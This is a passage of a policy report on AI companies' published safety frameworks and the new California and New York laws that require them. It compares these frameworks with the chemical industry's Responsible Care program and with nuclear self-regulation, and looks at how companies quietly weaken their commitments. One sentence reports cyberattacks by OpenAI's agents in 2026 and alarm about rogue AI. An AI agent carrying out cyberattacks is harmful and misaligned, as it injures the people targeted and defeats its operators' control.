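| Serious incidents | Report to the state's emergency office | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report to the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | A share of worldwide revenue |

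The details of the New York law come from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and those of its fines come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, according to the Governor of California (2025).

None of these American laws sets a detailed standard for what a framework must promise. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 pointed out that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for companies' plans. But SB 53 does require a company to comply with its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can limit its legal risk by promising less, or less precisely, since precise promises are easier to break.

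California may soon go further. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new rules, including the emergency shutdown, or "kill switch," from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The proposals would require independent oversight and set enforceable standards. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on them.

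### How a legal duty changes silence

Once publication is compulsory, a missing framework is better evidence of a company's legal position than of its opinions. A company above California's revenue threshold would be breaking the law if it published nothing there. If Mistral or Z.ai publishes nothing, it may be too small for the law to cover. Mistral has also signed the European code, under which companies give their frameworks to regulators, so it could have a framework that the public has never seen.

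Public silence can also mislead outsiders about accidents. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so from January a developer could report a disaster to the state within three days, as required, without telling anyone else. Outsiders could then wrongly accuse it of a cover-up.

Companies can also be silent about changes to their published frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether a reader could have learned of each change to the company's commitments from the company's own account. In 64% of cases the reader could not. Companies had hinted at about half of these changes, for example by mentioning the general subject without saying whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, and had not mentioned the rest. Readers could not have learned of 70% of the weakened commitments from the companies' accounts, compared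 with 52% of the strengthened ones.

Google DeepMind's framework once defined a dangerous level of automated research as one that substantially sped up progress, "e.g. 2x," compared with 2020 to 2024. A later version dropped both the number and the dates. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Counting the 173 new commitments as improvements lowers the share to 48%. AI models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu independently checked it. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it, but they agreed much more often about which changes it had not mentioned at all.

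The new laws only partly address this. California gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework and a justification, and the European code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires the list of every altered commitment that Zhu recommends. A legal minimum can even lower a voluntary standard. Microsoft used to promise a review of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve months, the European code's minimum. It described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations."

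### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a program of principles and management codes that every member had to accept. The codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and preparing for emergencies. For roughly the program's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies that ignored the codes.

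King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each plant with what was typical for its size and industry because large plants emit more. They then compared how quickly members and non-members of the program improved.

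Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work.

If non-members copied the codes and improved too, comparing them with members would understate the program's benefits. The program was also meant to improve more than pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. Companies may have had better reasons to follow the codes on accidents, because an accident is expensive for the company that has it and embarrassing for the rest, while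 a slow reduction in emissions attracts little notice.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators went further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute worked. Its title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could shut them all down.

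The institute sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. The institute grades the plant and discusses the results with the company's leaders. It also shared the grades at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a poorly run plant had to face the others.

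Besides embarrassment, operators with poor grades risked higher premiums, because their mutual insurance company took the institute's grades into account. The insurer also required membership in the institute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, could go further and fine an operator or close its plant.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the regulator acted. The institute criticized the plant for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and within about a year the chief executive and the president were gone.

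American plants became more reliable in the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It's hard to know how much the institute contributed, since the commission also tightened its rules after the accident and there were no non-members for comparison. The evidence that the institute worked is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, though Peach Bottom shows how the institute could influence a reluctant company.

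### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

| | Responsible Care, early years | Nuclear operators | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could others observe conduct? | Emissions, but not management | Yes, through inspections | Published documents, but little else at most companies |
| Did defectors pay? | Hardly | Premiums, embarrassment, possible closure | Criticism, and modest fines since 2026 |
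| Did one firm's accident hurt all? | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes | Partly |

Outsiders can observe much less at an AI company than the nuclear inspectors could. Two developers have admitted evaluators, but the developers chose the evaluators and set the terms, and no developer sends its own staff to inspect all the others. The chemical industry's experience also suggests that observation alone may not be enough. The federal government published members' emissions every year, so anyone could see that they were not improving faster, but the association did nothing about it.

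AI companies that break their promises face little penalty. When eight signatories missed the Seoul deadline, the governments that had organized the pledge could only ask again. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that must have a framework. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the act, which makes a penalty more likely but no larger. California's agencies have proposed a power to shut down dangerous models, which would be closer to what the nuclear regulator had.

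There is some evidence that one AI company's accident hurts the others. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 helped prompt Amodei's call for a slowdown, and alarm about rogue AI led to Newsom's order, which could bring new rules for every large developer in California. But AI companies compete for customers, whereas nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and did not gain from a neighbor's accident. An AI company can win over a rival's customers after an accident, and may hesitate to share safety lessons that would help the rival recover.

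Several AI companies' safety frameworks include competitor clauses, which roughly allow a company to lower its standards if a rival has lowered its own. A nuclear operator could not lower its standards just because a neighbor had, and would have expected its inspectors to object. This is another reason safety frameworks are more like early Responsible Care than like the nuclear institute, although the new laws and the evaluators have begun to narrow the difference.

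### Does silence mean there is no norm?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all publish a framework, so the practice is common enough to count as an industry norm among large American developers. Mistral and the leading Chinese developers do not publish one. The Seoul pledge also gave companies reason to expect a framework from each other. There is less evidence that companies would blame a rival for dropping its framework. METR and the Future of Life Institute publicly name companies without one, but there is no sign that rival developers complained when Mistral and Z.ai missed the Paris deadline.

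In December 2025 METR found nothing about the timing or frequency of tests in the frameworks of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. This doesn't show that the companies release models without testing them. They may consider testing too obvious to mention, or they may want to keep their schedules flexible.

A weakened promise does not prove that a practice has ended. OpenAI's first framework committed it to "continue to enable external research and government access." In April 2025 the company made this commitment discretionary and did not mention the change in its list of revisions. Nineteen months later it still gave four outside organizations continuing access to its systems.

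The best way to tell whether a practice is an unspoken norm is to see what happens when a company departs from it. If rivals, staff or customers object, they must have expected the company to follow it, even if nobody had written that down. If nobody objects to a public departure, there was probably no norm. This test works only when people can see the departure, so it is of little use for security or internal testing.

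The Pentagon dispute tested whether limits on military use had become an industry norm. OpenAI had claimed to share Anthropic's limits, but it signed a contract without the constraints Anthropic had sought. Anthropic was the only rival developer on record as criticizing the contract. At least two companies said they believed in the limits, but the industry had no norm that would stop a developer from signing.
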